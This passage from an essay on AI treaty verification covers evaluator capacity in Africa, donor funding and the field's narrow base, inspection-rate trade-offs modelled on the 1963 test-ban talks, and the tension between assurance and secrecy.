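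Poorer countries face a different obstacle, in that their evaluators may lack the resources for sustained testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines organizations that test AI systems in Africa. Two of them, Sunbird and Lelapa, had done high-quality evaluations with funding for individual projects. Once a project grant ends, though, an organization may be unable to keep testing a model as it is updated or to retain experienced staff. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated compute.

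Verification would also require suitable chips and experienced staff. A country without them would have to take the word of the United States, China or an international body. A grant for one more paper by an African researcher would do little to reduce that dependence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* recommends that international bodies provide funding over several years, dedicated compute and authority over what to evaluate.

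### An orphaned problem

Some people in the field call verification an orphaned problem. Many influential people have noticed it, including some who could get it solved, but hardly anyone has taken responsibility for it. Company leaders say they can't slow down unless their rivals do, and governments say the same of other governments. Both imply that verification is needed, without saying who should be responsible for it.

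On this view, the base is narrow because few people came, not because donors or established researchers kept others out. The available evidence mostly supports this. Baker and colleagues list basic needs such as research funding, pilot programmes and people to attack the designs, and a call for more people would be unlikely if researchers were turning them away. They suggested AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the Pentagon's research agency as possible funders.

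The shortage of people has its own causes, however. A hardware engineer can earn more at a chip company, a treaty lawyer has no AI treaty to work on, and Coefficient Giving's terms for general support favoured established organizations. Companies applied once donors offered money for enclosures and secure processors, and a comparable offer for inspection exercises or model treaty clauses might have drawn former inspectors and lawyers. These causes explain why so few people entered the field, but those who did still had to work on what funders would pay for.

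### How much uncertainty leaders would accept

The essay in War on the Rocks raises an objection that better devices would not answer. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, rather than scientific calculations, about how much doubt a government could accept and how much spying the visits would permit. The two sides also disagreed on other matters, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

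AI inspectors would face the same kind of choice. In the earlier example based on Shavit's scheme, inspecting about 63 chips every 30 days gave a 90 per cent chance of catching a secret run within a year. Raising the chance to 99 per cent would require inspecting about 127 chips, twice as many. The formula gives the number of inspections needed for each level of confidence, but it can't determine whether a president should accept a one-in-ten chance of missing a violation or insist on one in a hundred.

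More assurance also means less secrecy. A series of reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this information with satellite images and job advertisements, or store it until it had better AI to analyse it. An advance in AI might help an inspector find a forbidden run and also help the inspector's government learn things it was not meant to know. The inspected state would fear this and offer less information, and politicians on the other side could use the remaining doubt to demand more.

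The essay says a system needs "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to confirm for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore the rest. Much of the technical research already aims at something similar, including Shavit's hashes and the neutral data centre proposed by Harack and colleagues. According to the essay, it is still a conjecture that any of it would work against a determined state.

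The essay also draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compared missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it often sits beside equipment that a company has good reason to hide. A large computing cluster is as easy to recognize as a silo, but as with a fermenter, it is hard to tell what it is being used for, and inspecting it could expose company secrets. Most of the eleven works in the table are about making it easier to check what happens inside a cluster.

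Technical researchers had given the problem some attention. Baker and colleagues included an appendix on how to act on ambiguous findings, and Shavit noted that the strictest possible checks might make states less likely to comply. But both treated the matter briefly, and the large device grants went to reducing uncertainty rather than finding out how much of it governments would tolerate. Researchers could study that question cheaply by interviewing former negotiators, reading the records of past talks or running simulated ones, so cost is a poor explanation for the neglect. More likely, the people who set the agenda saw verification mainly as an engineering problem.

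That may have been the right order of work. Before 1963, governments could argue about the number of inspections because seismologists had already shown roughly what their instruments could and couldn't detect. AI negotiators would have much less evidence to argue from until someone has tested the equipment. The essay accepts that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. If one side expects a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance, it won't give up that lead, however sure it is that the other side would comply.

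### The case for a narrow base

People who share an office or have worked together can start a project without much formality. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher, says he has to vet strangers who apply to his team but can message someone he knows. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, says even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI in his view. Verification researchers were under similar time pressure. Shavit's paper was circulating while governments were still discussing their first AI safety summit.

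Long-term funding is a further advantage, because a group that depends on short contracts has to study what its clients want now. Open Philanthropy promised CSET money for five years and the Oxford initiative money for four, so both could plan work that had no immediate customer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* argues that the lack of such support in Africa prevents good evaluators from becoming permanent institutions.

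The strongest point in the donors' favour is that they paid for work almost no government wanted. ARIA was an exception. Before 2026, officials in Washington showed far more interest in export control than in treaties. *Transformer* reports that American federal agencies have little appetite for alignment research, and that most AI safety groups therefore turn to private donors. The *ChinaTalk* writer recalls that in 2019 many ideas about AI safety sounded like science fiction. Because these ideas were so far from politics, researchers could pursue unpopular questions without first satisfying officials. The Chinese system offers much less of that freedom. Without Western donors, the field would probably have been smaller rather than broader, and might have studied only export controls.

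*Transformer* still concludes that insularity harms AI safety, because ideas go unscrutinized and research is concentrated in a few clusters rather than spread across more approaches. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving, whose influence it examines, is also the outlet's main funder. This funding makes its criticism more credible, but it also shows how hard it is to find an observer of the field whom the same donors don't support.

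The defence is more convincing for the early years than for the next stage. A small group of acquaintances could invent Shavit's scheme or the FlexHEG faster than a committee of governments could. But the personal trust that saves time in Berkeley or Oxford does little to persuade an official in Beijing to rely on a rival's designs. Donors could keep making quick decisions and still reserve part of each funding round for people outside the circle, such as treaty lawyers, former inspectors and engineers who think the devices will fail.
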